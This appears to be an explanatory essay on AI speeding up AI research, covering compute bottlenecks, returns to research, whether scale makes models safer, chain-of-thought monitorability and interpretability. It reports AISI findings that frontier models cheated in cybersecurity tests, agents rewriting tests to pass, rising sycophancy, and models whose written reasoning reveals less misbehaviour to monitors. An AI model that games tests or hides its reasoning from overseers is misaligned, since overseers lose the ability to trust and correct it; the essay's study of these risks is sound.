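AI researchers test most ideas by training models. If agents propose a thousand ideas a day and a company has enough chips to test ten, another thousand ideas will not help much. This is the bottleneck objection to the second stage of the loop.

Economists describe how well one input can stand in for another with the elasticity of substitution, σ. Let L be research labour and K the compute available for experiments, both measured as multiples of their starting amounts. If the two are equally important at the start, total research effort R is

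R = (½L^ρ + ½K^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

With σ = 0.5, for example, ρ is −1 and the formula becomes R = 2 / (1/L + 1/K). If labour grows tenfold and compute stays at 1, effort rises to 2 / (0.1 + 1), or about 1.8 times its starting level. Even unlimited labour could only double effort. The table shows how much the result depends on σ when compute is fixed.

| Elasticity σ | Effort with 10× the labour | Effort with 100× the labour | Ceiling on effort |
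|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (labour is useless without more compute) | 1× | 1× | 1× |
| 0.5 | 1.8× | 2.0× | 2× |
| 1 | 3.2× | 10× | none |
| 2 | 4.3× | 30× | none |

Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to estimate σ in *Will compute bottlenecks prevent an intelligence explosion?* (2025), using data from leading AI laboratories. Their first model implied that labour substitutes easily for compute, as in the bottom row of the table. Their second accounted for frontier experiments needing more compute as models grow, so that the same chips can run fewer of them, and implied that labour and compute are close to perfect complements, as in the top row. The same data therefore support opposite conclusions about an intelligence explosion, depending on whether useful experiments have to be large.

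In METR's assessment, Cotra works backwards from the doubled pace of capability gains. Capability depends on both training compute and methods, and training compute did not grow any faster, so methods must be improving perhaps two to three times as fast as before. She assumes σ = 1, which means that effort rises with the square root of labour, so Anthropic's researchers would need to do four to nine times as much work. She thinks the current figure may be about ten because they have already used up easier ideas at a faster rate. Anthropic staff informally report a 12-fold gain.

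The agreement between these two numbers is weaker evidence than it looks, because Cotra's result depends on the value she assumes for σ. With σ = 2, the same acceleration would need only about three to six times the labour. With σ = 0.5, no amount of labour could more than double research effort. If AI has made methods improve more than twice as fast, either σ is above 0.5 or Anthropic also gave its researchers much more compute for experiments. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute, but a company can give experiments more compute without making its training runs grow faster.

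Davidson thinks the doubled pace counts against the most extreme version of the bottleneck objection, in which extra labour barely helps. It doesn't test the version he finds more plausible, in which fixed compute limits progress to several times today's pace. A company could speed up considerably and see no sign of that limit until it was close to it. With σ = 0.7, the ceiling in the formula is about five times the starting research effort. Doubling research effort then takes a little over five times the labour, compared with four times when σ = 1, a difference that present data couldn't reveal. Quadrupling it takes almost 200 times the labour, compared with 16 times when σ = 1.

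OpenAI's experience suggests that chips are already scarce. The company describes compute as a limiting factor that may become more important as other bottlenecks shrink. Its researchers ran a record number of experiments per person in August 2026, but they also had much more compute than in 2025. That month, OpenAI restricted work on its Astra model for security reasons, and the compute allocated to reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell 59% in a week. Researchers apparently had plenty of other experiments to run, because they moved other models onto the chips quickly enough to offset about 85% of the fall.

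### How quickly ideas get harder to find

The third stage depends on how much capability a given amount of research effort produces. Part of the faster progress in late 2025 came from causes other than AI, which Davidson takes as a sign that research had become somewhat more productive than he thought. Unless hiring or experiment compute also sped up, people who doubt that AI caused the acceleration should conclude that each unit of research effort now yields more, which strengthens the third stage.

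Past estimates of r fall on both sides of the threshold. Those that Tadepalli collects include 0.83 for computer chess, 1.2 and 1.26 for computer vision, and 1.89 for language models (range 1.07 to 3.21).

These estimates may be too high because they include the extra gains that scale-dependent methods brought as companies enlarged their training runs. Those gains would not occur in an intelligence explosion with fixed compute. Davidson accepts that this weakens the feedback loop, but only a little if companies measure efficiency as often as he thinks they do.

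His invented figures show that a modest correction could still matter. In his example, the correction cuts a year's efficiency gain from 3.3-fold to 2.5-fold. If research inputs grow about 2.4-fold a year, as Tadepalli assumes, r falls from 1.4 to about 1.07, losing most of its margin above the threshold. The correction can be much larger over a longer period. In Gundlach and colleagues' reconstruction of progress from 2012 to 2023, methods that work equally well at every scale improved efficiency by only about 9% a year. Dividing that by the same growth in inputs gives an r of about 0.1, far too low for an explosion. That figure is best treated as a pessimistic extreme, because it excludes everything companies gained from methods that depend on scale, some of which would still help at today's fixed scale.

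### Tadepalli's two conditions

Using a single r assumes that many weak researchers are equivalent to one excellent one. Tadepalli's model drops this assumption by separating capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do at all, from efficiency, the amount of research a unit of inference compute produces on those tasks. Holding chips and human staff fixed, he finds that progress accelerates indefinitely only if capability and efficiency both improve fast enough.

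If only efficiency improves, the tasks that AI can't do hold everything back. Should AI do a share α of the tasks, with unlimited compute for them, total research can reach at most

(1 − α)^(−1/(1 − σ))

times what the human staff could do alone. Here σ describes how far progress on one task can make up for a lack of it on another, and his central value is 0.61. With half the tasks automated the ceiling is about six times the human output, and with nine-tenths automated it is over 350 times. If only capability improves, the company spreads the same number of AI workers over more tasks. A laboratory with 100 people and enough compute for the equivalent of 900 more can never do more than ten times the original research, even if AI can handle nearly every task.

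To see whether progress is fast enough, Tadepalli compares the growth rate of each kind of improvement with that of research staff, which grows about 2.4-fold a year. He estimates that efficiency improves about 2.5-fold a year, based mainly on the fall in inference compute needed to reach a fixed score on a science benchmark. The ratio of the two growth rates, on a logarithmic scale, is 1.07, just above the threshold of 1. For capability, he uses METR's time horizons. Given his estimate of how research work is divided between short and long tasks, each doubling of the horizon automates about 60% of the work that only people could do before. He counts only the 46% of horizon growth that he attributes to better software. The resulting ratio is 3.45, well above the threshold.

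Both numbers are very uncertain, so Tadepalli ran 200,000 simulations with different plausible values for each input:

| Result | Share of simulations |
|---|---|
| Both conditions hold, and progress accelerates indefinitely | 49% |
| Only capability improves fast enough | 37% |
| Only efficiency improves fast enough | 7% |
| Neither does | 7% |

Tadepalli warns that 49% is not the probability of an explosion, because it depends on the ranges he chose for the inputs. His firmer finding is that efficiency is the weaker of the two in 80% of the simulations. Knowing the true rate of efficiency progress would remove 45% of the uncertainty about the outcome, compared with 24% for all the other inputs together. None of the simulations with the slowest fifth of efficiency progress produced an explosion, while 85% of those with the fastest fifth did. The dispute over how much methods improve each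 year therefore bears directly on whether an explosion will occur.

Passing the threshold would not make an explosion sudden. In the simple loop described earlier, an r of 1.07 makes each doubling of total research take 95% as long as the one before. After ten doublings, or a thousandfold increase in research, a doubling would still take over 60% as long as the first.

The model also leaves out compute for experiments, which Tadepalli calls one of the biggest potential bottlenecks. This probably makes his results too favourable to an explosion, because laboratories increased their experiment compute during the years he studied, and some of the efficiency gain he compares with staff growth may have come from the extra chips. Another omission has the opposite effect, because the model treats an AI that is much better than any person at choosing which research to pursue as only a more efficient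 worker. Other forecasters expect such judgement to drive an explosion.

### Naam's case against an explosion

In *The Singularity Is Further Than It Appears* (2014), Ramez Naam argued against runaway progress on the grounds that building a mind twice as intelligent is probably more than twice as hard. If the difficulty grows with the square of the intelligence, an AI twice as intelligent as the entire team that built it could design a new AI only √2, or about 1.41, times as intelligent as the team. The new AI would be about 70% as intelligent as the one that designed it, so progress would not run away.

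If the number of researchers grows in proportion to intelligence, Naam's square law is the case r = 0.5, in which each doubling takes 41% longer than the last. The logic is sound, but the square was an assumption, and estimates from chess, vision and language models mostly suggest that difficulty rises more slowly. However, these estimates measure software efficiency, and intelligence in Naam's sense might be harder to improve.

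Naam recently found that time horizons are dozens of times longer on benchmarks than in real work, which gives the sceptical case better evidence. This gap bears directly on the first stage of the loop, because research is full of the messy tasks that benchmarks leave out. A gain in ECI may therefore add less research labour than it appears to. METR's finding of a doubled pace has the same limitation, since it applies to well-specified tasks.

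A large gap between benchmarks and real work would delay the automation of research but would not necessarily prevent compounding, because compounding depends on growth rates. At the central values in Tadepalli's model, the capability condition would still just hold if real-work horizons grew at a third of the benchmark rate. Naam's objection is more serious if AI can never do some research tasks. If AI never learned to do a tenth of the work, such as deciding which surprising result to trust, and progress elsewhere could not make up for it, total research could never exceed ten times what the human staff could do alone.

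## Whether larger models are safer or easier to oversee

If AI speeds up AI research, more capable models will arrive sooner, so it matters whether they are also safer. Some researchers expect them to be. A weak model may misread a request and delete files its user wanted to keep, while a stronger one works out which files the user meant, or asks. Larger models have also learned more about what people value, because they are better at predicting text about right and wrong. On this view, scaling makes models safer even if nobody understands how they work.

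### Knowing what people want and doing it

This argument covers mistakes that come from misunderstanding, but a model can also understand a request and do something else. Suppose a user tells a coding agent to fix a program until it passes its tests. If asked whether rewriting the tests would count, the agent answers no. It may still rewrite them, because reinforcement learning rewarded it whenever tests passed. Scale makes the agent better at inferring what the user wants, but also at finding such shortcuts.

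A stronger claim is that smarter systems will want to behave well. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) presents the argument that intelligence goes with cooperative behaviour among people, and that a capable AI might find that alliances with humans serve its own ends. It also quotes the usual reply, that sociopaths can be intelligent and know moral rules without following them. Ren and colleagues distrust verbal arguments on both sides, with some reason, since each sounds plausible until one hears the other, and they took measurements instead.

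### Safety scores that rise with capability, and scores that fall

The team collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 tests of ability, such as mathematics and general knowledge. They combined these into one capability score, using the weighted sum that varied most between models, which accounted for about 71% of the variation. They then ranked the models by capability and by each safety test, and calculated the correlation between the rankings. A correlation of 1 means the two rankings are identical, and −1 means one is the reverse of the other. They did the same with training compute for the 21 models whose compute they could estimate. On every test in the table, a higher score means a safer model.

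| Safety test | What earns a high score | Correlation with capability | Correlation with training compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral norms | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 | 0.83 |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers of the kind people prefer | 0.79 | 0.80 |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating demographic groups alike | 0.33 | 0.34 |
| Human jailbreaks | Resisting prompts written to defeat safeguards | −0.31 | −0.15 |
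| MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding harm to others in text adventure games | −0.50 | −0.32 |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the answer the user prefers | −0.67 | −0.67 |
| WMDP, biosecurity | Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −0.88 | −0.91 |

Ordinary capability tests have an average correlation of 0.68 with each other, so the first three safety tests are hard to tell apart from capability tests. The same was true of about half of all the safety tests. A company could improve its scores on them by training a larger model and then advertise the result as progress on safety. Ren and colleagues call this safetywashing.

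The results fit the distinction between knowing and doing fairly well. More capable models were better at recognising moral norms, but they flattered users more and did somewhat worse on harm in the games. Ren and colleagues warn against assuming that every test will follow this pattern. The evidence is also weaker than some of the correlations suggest. MACHIAVELLI scores barely differed between models, so the correlation of −0.50 reflects how models ranked on small differences. The models also came from several developers and differed in data and post-training as well as size. Chat training does not fully explain the sycophancy result, because models without it showed nearly the same correlation (−0.66).

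The same safety property can appear to depend on scale under one formula but not under another. Calibration, for example, is how well a model's stated confidence matches how often it is right. A model that is 90% confident and right 90% of the time is perfectly calibrated, and so is one that is 60% confident and right 60% of the time. A common measure called the Brier score, where lower is better, gives the first model 0.09 and the second 0.24, because it also penalises a model for being unsure. Across language models, good Brier scores had a correlation of 0.96 with accuracy, but the correlation was 0.20 for a measure of only the mismatch between confidence and results.

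Ren and colleagues build on Sutton's argument that methods using more computation eventually outperform others. They conclude that safety researchers should work on the faults that scale won't fix or will make worse. This advice is sensible, but overall risk depends on more than the number of faults. For example, a model that misunderstands fewer requests but knows more about making weapons could be more dangerous on balance.

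All these models date from 2024 or earlier, and the correlations may not hold for today's models. The trend on TruthfulQA has already reversed once. When Lin, Hilton and Evans introduced the benchmark in 2021, the largest models were generally the least truthful, because they had learned popular falsehoods more thoroughly. By the time Ren and colleagues ran their study, more capable models scored higher.

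### Tasks that get worse with size

TruthfulQA was an early case of inverse scaling, in which larger models do worse. *Inverse Scaling* (McKenzie et al., 2023) describes the 11 winning tasks from the Inverse Scaling Prize, a contest to find more cases. In one task, the model is told to complete a well-known saying with an unexpected word. Larger models had memorised the saying better and were more likely to give the usual ending instead.

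Many of these downward trends reversed at larger scale. In *Inverse Scaling Can Become U-Shaped*, Wei and colleagues tested a model trained with about five times as much compute as the largest in the contest. Only four of the 11 tasks still got worse with size. On six others, performance fell and then recovered. A trend over a limited range of sizes, whether downward or upward, is therefore poor evidence about much larger models.

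Using more computing power at inference can also make models' answers worse. *The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026) cites several studies from 2025 in which longer reasoning had this effect. The paper itself examines what kind of mistakes models make and whether the kind changes as models grow.

### Consistent and inconsistent failures

A model that pursues the wrong goal fails in the same direction each time. A model that loses its way fails differently on every attempt. To separate the two, Hägele and colleagues put the same question to a model at least 30 times and split its error into two parts:

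error = bias² + variance

Bias is the error in the model's typical answer, and variance is how much its answers scatter around that typical answer. The paper's main measure, error-incoherence, is the share of total error that comes from variance. It is 0 when every failure is the same and 1 when failures follow no pattern.

Incoherence is the share of a model's error that comes from variance, so it can rise while the model improves. Suppose a small model has an error of 0.40, with 0.30 from bias and 0.10 from variance. Its incoherence is 25%. If a larger model has 0.05 of each, its total error is a quarter of the small model's and its variance is half, but its incoherence is twice as high, at 50%.

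The team tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the open Qwen3 family on science questions, general knowledge, programming and questions about AI risk. Length had the clearest effect, with failures becoming less consistent as models reasoned for longer or took more actions. Harder questions take longer, which might explain this, so the team also split the answers to each science question by whether they used more or less reasoning than usual. Accuracy was similar in both halves, but errors were considerably less consistent in the half with more reasoning. The team found the same pattern in programming.

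Model size had mixed effects. In the Qwen3 models, which had up to 32 billion parameters, larger models made more consistent errors on easy questions. On the hardest questions, incoherence stayed level or rose with size, though the trend was noisy. The researchers also trained small transformers to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical function. As these models grew, bias fell much faster than variance, which means they learned the right goal sooner than they learned to pursue it consistently over many steps.

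Hägele and colleagues conclude that future AI failures may look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a bad goal. That would be partly good news, but their experiments support the conclusion only loosely. Most of the tasks had a right answer, and scattered mistakes about physics are weak evidence of what a model would do if it had a reason to deceive. The researchers also believe that none of their tasks rewarded the wrong thing. Where training does reward the wrong thing, as with the agent that rewrites its tests, they worry that bias would dominate, because greater capability reduces the other sources of error but not this one.

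Inconsistent failures are also hard to oversee. If a model does something harmful in a random 1% of runs, an evaluator who tests it 100 times has a 37% chance of never seeing the failure. Averaging many answers removes much of the inconsistency, and the researchers found that variance was inversely proportional to the number of answers they combined. But averaging doesn't work for actions such as sending an email, because the first attempt has already taken effect.

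### How much developers' training choices matter

Comparisons between recent models give some idea of whether scale or training matters more. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) looked for cheating in its cybersecurity tests. According to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, it ran each model 475 times and counted as cheating any action outside the rules that the model took to reach its goal. GPT-5.4 cheated in 14.1% of runs, GPT-5.5 in 11.4% and GPT-5.6 Sol in 12.6%. With that many runs, chance alone can move each figure by about three points either way, so these three successive OpenAI models show no clear trend. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 cheated in 9.1%. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* quotes AISI's explanation that cheating is shaped substantially by training techniques,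 including alignment training, and "not just raw capability".

AISI thinks some of this cheating may come from models misreading the rules. When it asked models about their attempted cheating, they described it as wrong less than half the time and often presented it as allowed. If some did misread the rules, better comprehension would help in those cases, but it would also help a model make more convincing excuses for deliberate cheating.

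AISI's figures alone can't separate the effects of training and capability. To compare scale and training more cleanly, researchers could give the same post-training to models of several sizes, and several kinds of post-training to models of one size, then count how often each model cheats. Even clear evidence that training matters would not settle whether improving understanding makes AI safer faster than scaling compute does, because developers can use trial and error to find a training method that reduces cheating.

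### Reasoning that people can read

Overseers do not have to rely on a model behaving well if they can catch misbehaviour in time. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) defines monitorability as the degree to which people can tell, from a system's actions, outputs and other evidence, what it is doing and whether it works as intended. The most useful evidence in recent years has been the chain of thought. An agent planning to rewrite its tests will often say so in its reasoning first, so people or another model acting as a monitor can stop it.

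Models write out their reasoning partly because they need to. An ordinary transformer passes each token through a fixed number of layers, which limits how many dependent steps it can take before producing the next one. To solve a longer problem, it writes down an intermediate result and reads it back, using English text as working memory. Developers wanted chains of thought because they raised scores, but the text also gave them a readable account of much of the model's reasoning, with almost no extra effort and no need to interpret the weights.

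Whether reading a model's chain of thought counts as understanding the model depends on how much the text predicts. The text can leave out the real reason for a decision, so reading it is not the same as knowing what the network computes. But a monitor that reads it can often predict misbehaviour. According to OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability*, this can work far better than monitoring actions and outputs alone.

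OpenAI's *Monitoring Monitorability* measures how easily a model can be overseen by having GPT-5 read its reasoning. The score is the share of misbehaviour the monitor catches multiplied by the share of good behaviour it correctly lets pass. A monitor that catches 90% of misbehaviour and passes 80% of good behaviour scores 0.72. One that flags everything scores 0, because it lets nothing pass, and one that flags half of all cases at random scores 0.25.

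Longer chains of thought were generally easier to monitor. The researchers also found that a smaller model that reasons for longer can match a larger model that reasons briefly, and is easier to monitor. In that comparison, oversight is somewhat easier when capability comes from inference compute rather than pretraining, but this safer choice takes more compute for every answer.

### Why readable reasoning may fade

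A larger model may not need to write so much down. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), a joint warning from researchers at several organisations, also described ways in which training could spoil the text that remains:

- Reinforcement learning that rewards only correct answers gives a model no reason to keep its reasoning in clear English, so the language may drift as developers scale it up.
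- If developers reward reasoning that looks good, a model may learn to write reassuring text that no longer reflects how it reaches decisions.
- Even when they reward only the final answer, the same weights produce both answer and reasoning, so pressure on one can change the other.
- A company that uses a monitor to find faults and then adjusts its training may, over many rounds, end up selecting models whose reasoning gives less away.

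OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), by Jeffrey Wang and colleagues, examined where the decline comes from. It measured how pretraining, architecture, reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models affect two abilities that would make a model harder to monitor. The first is solving problems without a chain of thought. The second, controllability, is shaping the text of its reasoning on request.

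Models with a lower-loss pretrained base were better at reasoning without writing out their steps, and some architecture changes had the same effect. Reinforcement learning and model-written data could make models better at controlling their written reasoning. As the researchers acknowledge, both abilities are imperfect proxies for how hard a model is to monitor, because a model that could hide its reasoning may still write it down. They still conclude that models will become harder to monitor as they scale.

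Pachocki, who proposed loss as a measure of intelligence, also helped supervise this study. Its result implies that the fall in OpenAI's loss from 0.91 to about 0.76 brought more unwritten reasoning as well as better mathematics. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) presents further evidence of a strong correlation between lower loss and such reasoning. draganover urges every leading company to publish how long a task its models can do without a chain of thought, next to their loss, as OpenAI has done. This figure would be useful because if a model can complete a ten-minute task without writing anything, a monitor that reads only its written reasoning could miss a plan of that length.

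Architecture could speed up the change. A looped transformer passes its internal state through the same layers several times before it produces a token, so it can take more reasoning steps without writing them out. *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (2026) tested two looped models from the Ouro family on eight tasks. On most tasks, the written reasoning stayed about the same length when the number of loops rose from four to eight. Changes in length were not significantly related to changes in monitorability, so the length of a chain of thought is a poor guide to how much it reveals.

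GPT-6 Astra reportedly uses a looped design. According to the system card quoted in *Astra is hard to monitor*, the model's reasoning contained less evidence of its misbehaviour than earlier models' reasoning did. Constantin (2026) notes in *Astra appears to think without showing its work* that Pachocki had co-written the 2025 warning, which asked developers to report such changes.

The evidence on post-training is less settled. In March 2026 OpenAI reported that models were surprisingly bad at controlling their reasoning text. Among open-weight models, larger ones were somewhat better at it, though the effect tapered off with size, but more post-training and longer reasoning quickly made models worse. That seems to conflict with the November finding that reinforcement learning can increase control. Post-training methods vary widely, so the two findings could both be right for the methods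 tested. If so, developers can partly influence how well models control their reasoning text by choosing how to post-train them.

The trend is clearer for frontier models. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) conclude from AISI's tests of unreleased models that many properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening, some faster than the institute had expected.

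### Training models to stay readable

Developers might be able to reverse some of this loss with further training. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Bakker and Anwar, 2026) proposes an extra stage of post-training that rewards a model when its chain of thought is informative about its output. Before seeing the reasoning, a reader who thinks the model is equally likely to answer yes or no has one bit of uncertainty. If reading the chain of thought reduces that to 0.2 bits, the text has supplied 0.8 bits of information, and training rewards the model for supplying more. The method uses no monitor, so it does not directly teach the model to satisfy one.

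The researchers tested the method on three models whose reasoning they had deliberately made harder to monitor. They had compressed the reasoning of one, trained another against a monitor and trained the third on invented documents. The method made all three easier to monitor. It also helped monitors predict unsafe responses from models the researchers had not altered in these ways.

These results weaken the claim that scaling must make models unreadable, but they come from test models, and it is uncertain how well the method would work on a model that can solve hard problems without writing anything. A monitor can also predict what a model will do from its text without learning why. For example, an agent could write "I will now change the test file" and leave out that it knows the user would object. The monitor could still stop the change, but researchers might have to look inside the network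 to find the motive, if interpretability methods are good enough by then.

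## Whether understanding networks makes them more capable

Researchers who look inside a network to find its motives may also learn how to build a better one. The NanoGPT speedrun suggests that this is uncommon, since most of its gains came from trying things and keeping what worked. Understanding contributed to an improvement if someone used an explanation to choose the change, but an explanation found after the change already worked may have contributed nothing, even if it is correct.

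### Tuning a small model in place of a large one

Developers have to choose many settings before training, such as the learning rate, which controls how far each step moves the weights. Trying many settings on a very large model is too expensive, so they tune a small one and hope the settings carry over, but often they don't. In *Tensor Programs V*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2022) widened a simple network from 256 neurons per layer to 8,192. The best learning rate shifted about tenfold, and the small network's best setting gave very bad results on the large one.

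Each neuron adds up signals from every neuron in the layer before it. The sum of n independent random numbers of typical size 1 has a typical size of √n, so a designer who wants the sum to stay the same size at any width n must multiply it by c = α/√n, where α is a constant. If the designer finds that c = 0.1 works at n = 100 and copies it to n = 10,000, the sums will be ten times too large. Keeping α = 1 and recalculating c from the formula gives the right multiplier at any width.

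Training adds a further problem. Consider a tiny network that multiplies its input x by n weights u and then by n weights v, so that its output is (v·u)x. By convention, the entries of u start with a typical size of 1 and those of v with 1/√n. One training step adds a multiple θ of u to v, and the same multiple of v to u. The product v·u then becomes

v·u + θ(u·u) + θ(v·v) + θ²(u·v)

Because u·u is a sum of n squares, it is about n, so the step changes the output by about 256θ in the narrow network and 8,192θ in the wide one. Lowering the learning rate for the whole network would prevent this, but some layers would then learn too little.

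Maximal update parametrization, or μP, gives each kind of layer its own rule. In this example, v starts with entries of size 1/n, its learning rate is divided by n, and the learning rate of u is multiplied by n. The second and third terms then both come to about θ at any width, so a learning rate that suits the narrow network also suits the wide one. The procedure has three steps:

1. Set up the large model according to μP.
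2. Build a much narrower version and tune its settings.
3. Copy those settings to the large model without further tuning.

Yang and colleagues tuned a model with 40 million parameters and copied its settings to one with 6.7 billion. The large model beat the published results of the GPT-3 model of the same size, and the tuning used 7% as much compute as pretraining. Trying even ten combinations of settings at full size would have used ten times as much compute as pretraining.

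In this case the theory clearly came first. Earlier papers in the same series had derived the mathematics of very wide networks, and *Tensor Programs V* was its first major practical use. However, settings that prevent overfitting, such as weight decay, do not transfer. The evidence for transfer to deeper models or longer training runs comes from experiments with transformers, whereas transfer across width also has theoretical support.

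Scaling laws are a more modest kind of theory, since they describe how loss falls without fully explaining why. Laboratories can still use them to decide how to divide a budget between a larger network and more text. The Chinchilla law came before the model that confirmed it, but the earlier law from Kaplan and colleagues, presented with equal confidence, had led to a worse division. The choice of formula can also make forecasts more accurate. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) fitted the Chinchilla formula to small runs and used it to predict the loss of a model with 8 billion parameters. The formula predicted 2.61 and the actual loss was 2.72, while a simple power law without a floor predicted 2.25.

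### From induction heads to new architectures

Interpretability's best-known contribution to model design began with the study of induction heads in transformers. An attention head is a component that copies information from some earlier tokens, and an induction head is an attention head that continues a repeated pattern. If a text contains A followed by B, and A appears again, the induction head raises the probability of B. For example, after "The cat sat on the mat. The cat", it makes "sat" more likely. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson et al., 2022) argued that these heads play a major part in in-context learning, a model's ability to pick up a pattern from its prompt without any change to its weights.

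Later experiments support this for simple patterns. In *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025), researchers switched off every induction head in three small models that were learning invented token sequences. Two of the models fell to chance and the third got much worse, while switching off the same number of other heads made little difference. Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues have since worked out mathematically how the mechanism forms during training in a simplified transformer, in *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025). All of this explains the transformer's success in hindsight, because its designers introduced it years before anyone described an induction head.

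The discovery did help people who wanted to replace attention. Attention compares every token with every earlier one, so doubling the length of a text quadruples the work. State space models avoid this by reading the text into a fixed-size memory, but they predicted language less well. In *Hungry Hungry Hippos*, Fu, Dao and colleagues (2022) used the research on induction heads to find out why. They gave small models two tests. In the induction test, a model had to repeat the token that had followed a special marker. In the recall test, it saw several pairs of tokens and had to complete one of them. The last column of the table gives larger models' perplexity on web text. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss, so lower is better.

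| Type of layer | Induction test | Recall test | Perplexity on web text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 5% | 25% | – |
| S4D (state space) | 35.6% | 86.0% | 24.9 |
| Gated State Spaces | 6.8% | 78.0% | 24.0 |
| H3 (the new layer) | 100% | 99.8% | 21.0 |
| Attention | 100% | 100% | 20.6 |

Fu and colleagues concluded that the older layers could not reliably remember a token after a particular event or compare tokens across a text. They designed H3 to do both, with one memory that shifts recent tokens along, another that holds information for longer, and multiplications that compare the stored tokens with new ones. H3 closed most of the gap with attention on real text, so the diagnosis led to a more capable model. Combining H3 with two attention layers beat the transformer, with a perplexity of 19.6. But Gated State Spaces with two attention layers came close at 19.8, which suggests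 that most of this further improvement came from the attention layers.

In *Hyena Hierarchy* (2023), Poli, Massaroli and colleagues made the recall and induction tests harder and used them to design the Hyena architecture. Hyena mixes each token with all earlier ones through a convolution, whose learned weights depend on the distance between tokens, and then multiplies the result by signals computed from the text. A Hyena model with 335 million parameters matched a transformer's perplexity with 20% less training compute.

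That result did not hold up against stronger transformers. In *Zoology* (2023), Arora, Eyuboglu and colleagues, including two of Hyena's designers, found that such architectures still performed worse than attention. They traced 82% of the gap to the 6.4% of tokens that required recalling something mentioned earlier in the text. On those tokens, a transformer with 70 million parameters beat a Hyena model 20 times its size.

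The earlier tests had missed the problem because they required only one recall, at a fixed place, from a small vocabulary. Suppose a story introduces "Inspector Okafor" and mentions "Inspector" again ten or four hundred words later. Attention can find the first mention at either distance, but Hyena's convolution uses the same weights for every text, whatever the distance. Arora and colleagues found that hybrids with some attention, applied where the text required recall, closed 97.4% of the gap. Diagnoses from interpretability had led to two improvements in the architecture, but between them, researchers could mistake a partial solution for a complete one because the test was too simple.

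Hyena has mainly been used in biology. *Near-Lossless Model Compression Enables Longer Context Inference in DNA Large Language Models* (2025) describes Evo 2, a model built on a successor to Hyena and trained on about 9.3 trillion letters of DNA from more than 128,000 genomes. It can process about a million letters at once. The largest version of Evo 2 has 40 billion parameters, according to *Systems and Algorithms for Convolutional Multi-Hybrid Language Models at Scale* (2025), which introduced the successor.

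In language, hybrids that mix attention with cheaper layers won. *Massive Activations in Hybrid Linear Attention Large Language Models* (2026) lists several families of them, including Qwen3.5, which has one full attention layer for every three cheaper ones. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) reports the same ratio with a layer called Kimi Delta Attention. This layer looks up what its memory already holds for a given key, then writes in only the difference from the new value, so recall is an explicit part of its design. But the model's developers chose the layer by experiment. In models with 5 to 15 billion parameters, it lowered loss by about 0.02 compared with the alternative and raised mathematics scores by two to six percentage points. Understanding recall helps people see what a layer needs to do, but they still have to train models to find out which layer does it best.

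### Training on a model's internals

Interpretability can also change how developers train a model without changing its architecture, as in Anthropic's 2025 work on persona vectors. A persona vector is a direction in a model's internal activity that separates replies showing a trait, such as sycophancy, from neutral replies. Researchers find it by averaging the activity over each set of replies and subtracting one average from the other. In preventative steering, they add the vector to the model's activity while training on data that might teach the trait. Because the vector already pushes the model toward the trait, training tends to build less of it into the weights. Developers remove the vector before anyone uses the model.

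In *Anatomy of Post-Training*, Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026) point out that researchers had tested such methods mainly on small datasets built to teach one bad habit. At the interpretability company Goodfire, they tried related methods on Dolci, a widely used open dataset of paired replies in which one reply is marked as better. Before training, they compared the features active in the preferred and rejected replies. The comparison predicted 90% of the variation in how strongly different groups of features changed during training. It also showed that some examples taught models to comply with unsafe requests, and tests confirmed that the trained models were worse at resisting them.

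Correcting these faults was harder than finding them. The most consistent method subtracted a score for the unwanted feature from the training reward, which improved refusals of harmful requests in models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. The first version of steering worked poorly and partly weakened the direction it was meant to strengthen. The team also targeted four narrower faults, including flattery in physics conversations and invented links to sensitive resources. The best method reduced all four on average, but the reduction was statistically significant only for the links. These experiments mostly changed the models' behaviour and tried to preserve their general ability, so they are weak evidence that understanding makes models more capable.

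*Features as Rewards* (Prasad, Watts and colleagues, 2026), another Goodfire study, comes closer to a gain in capability. Its aim was to reduce hallucinations, or false claims that a model presents as fact. Earlier work had suggested that a model's internal activity can contain information about whether a claim is true even when the model can't state it. The team used Gemini 2.5 Pro with web search to check claims made by a smaller model, Gemma 3 12B. They then trained probes, small networks that read Gemma's internal activity, to predict the results. When a probe flagged a claim, Gemma could keep, retract or correct it, and other probes graded the attempt. The team used those grades as rewards in reinforcement learning.

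The full system produced 58% fewer hallucinations than the original model. Of that reduction, 10 percentage points came from the trained model making fewer false claims on its own. Inserting corrections into the text as Gemma wrote it made the rest of the answer more careful, which accounted for another 35 points, and the corrections themselves accounted for 13. The untrained model, with the same probes and inserted corrections, produced roughly 31% fewer hallucinations, so the 58% figure overstates what the new training contributed, though that contribution was substantial. The 58% figure also includes the benefit of choosing the best of 32 attempted corrections each time.

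Cost is a stronger argument for the method. Over the first 300 training steps, running the probes cost about $3,800, compared with an estimated $344,000 for having Gemini check every correction. With 256 attempts to choose from, the probes also beat Gemma's grading of its own corrections by nearly 15 percentage points. Gemma's score on the MMLU exam fell by two points, and its scores on nine other tests changed by no more than one point. Because Gemini both supplied the training labels and judged the results, some of its mistakes could have counted as improvements.

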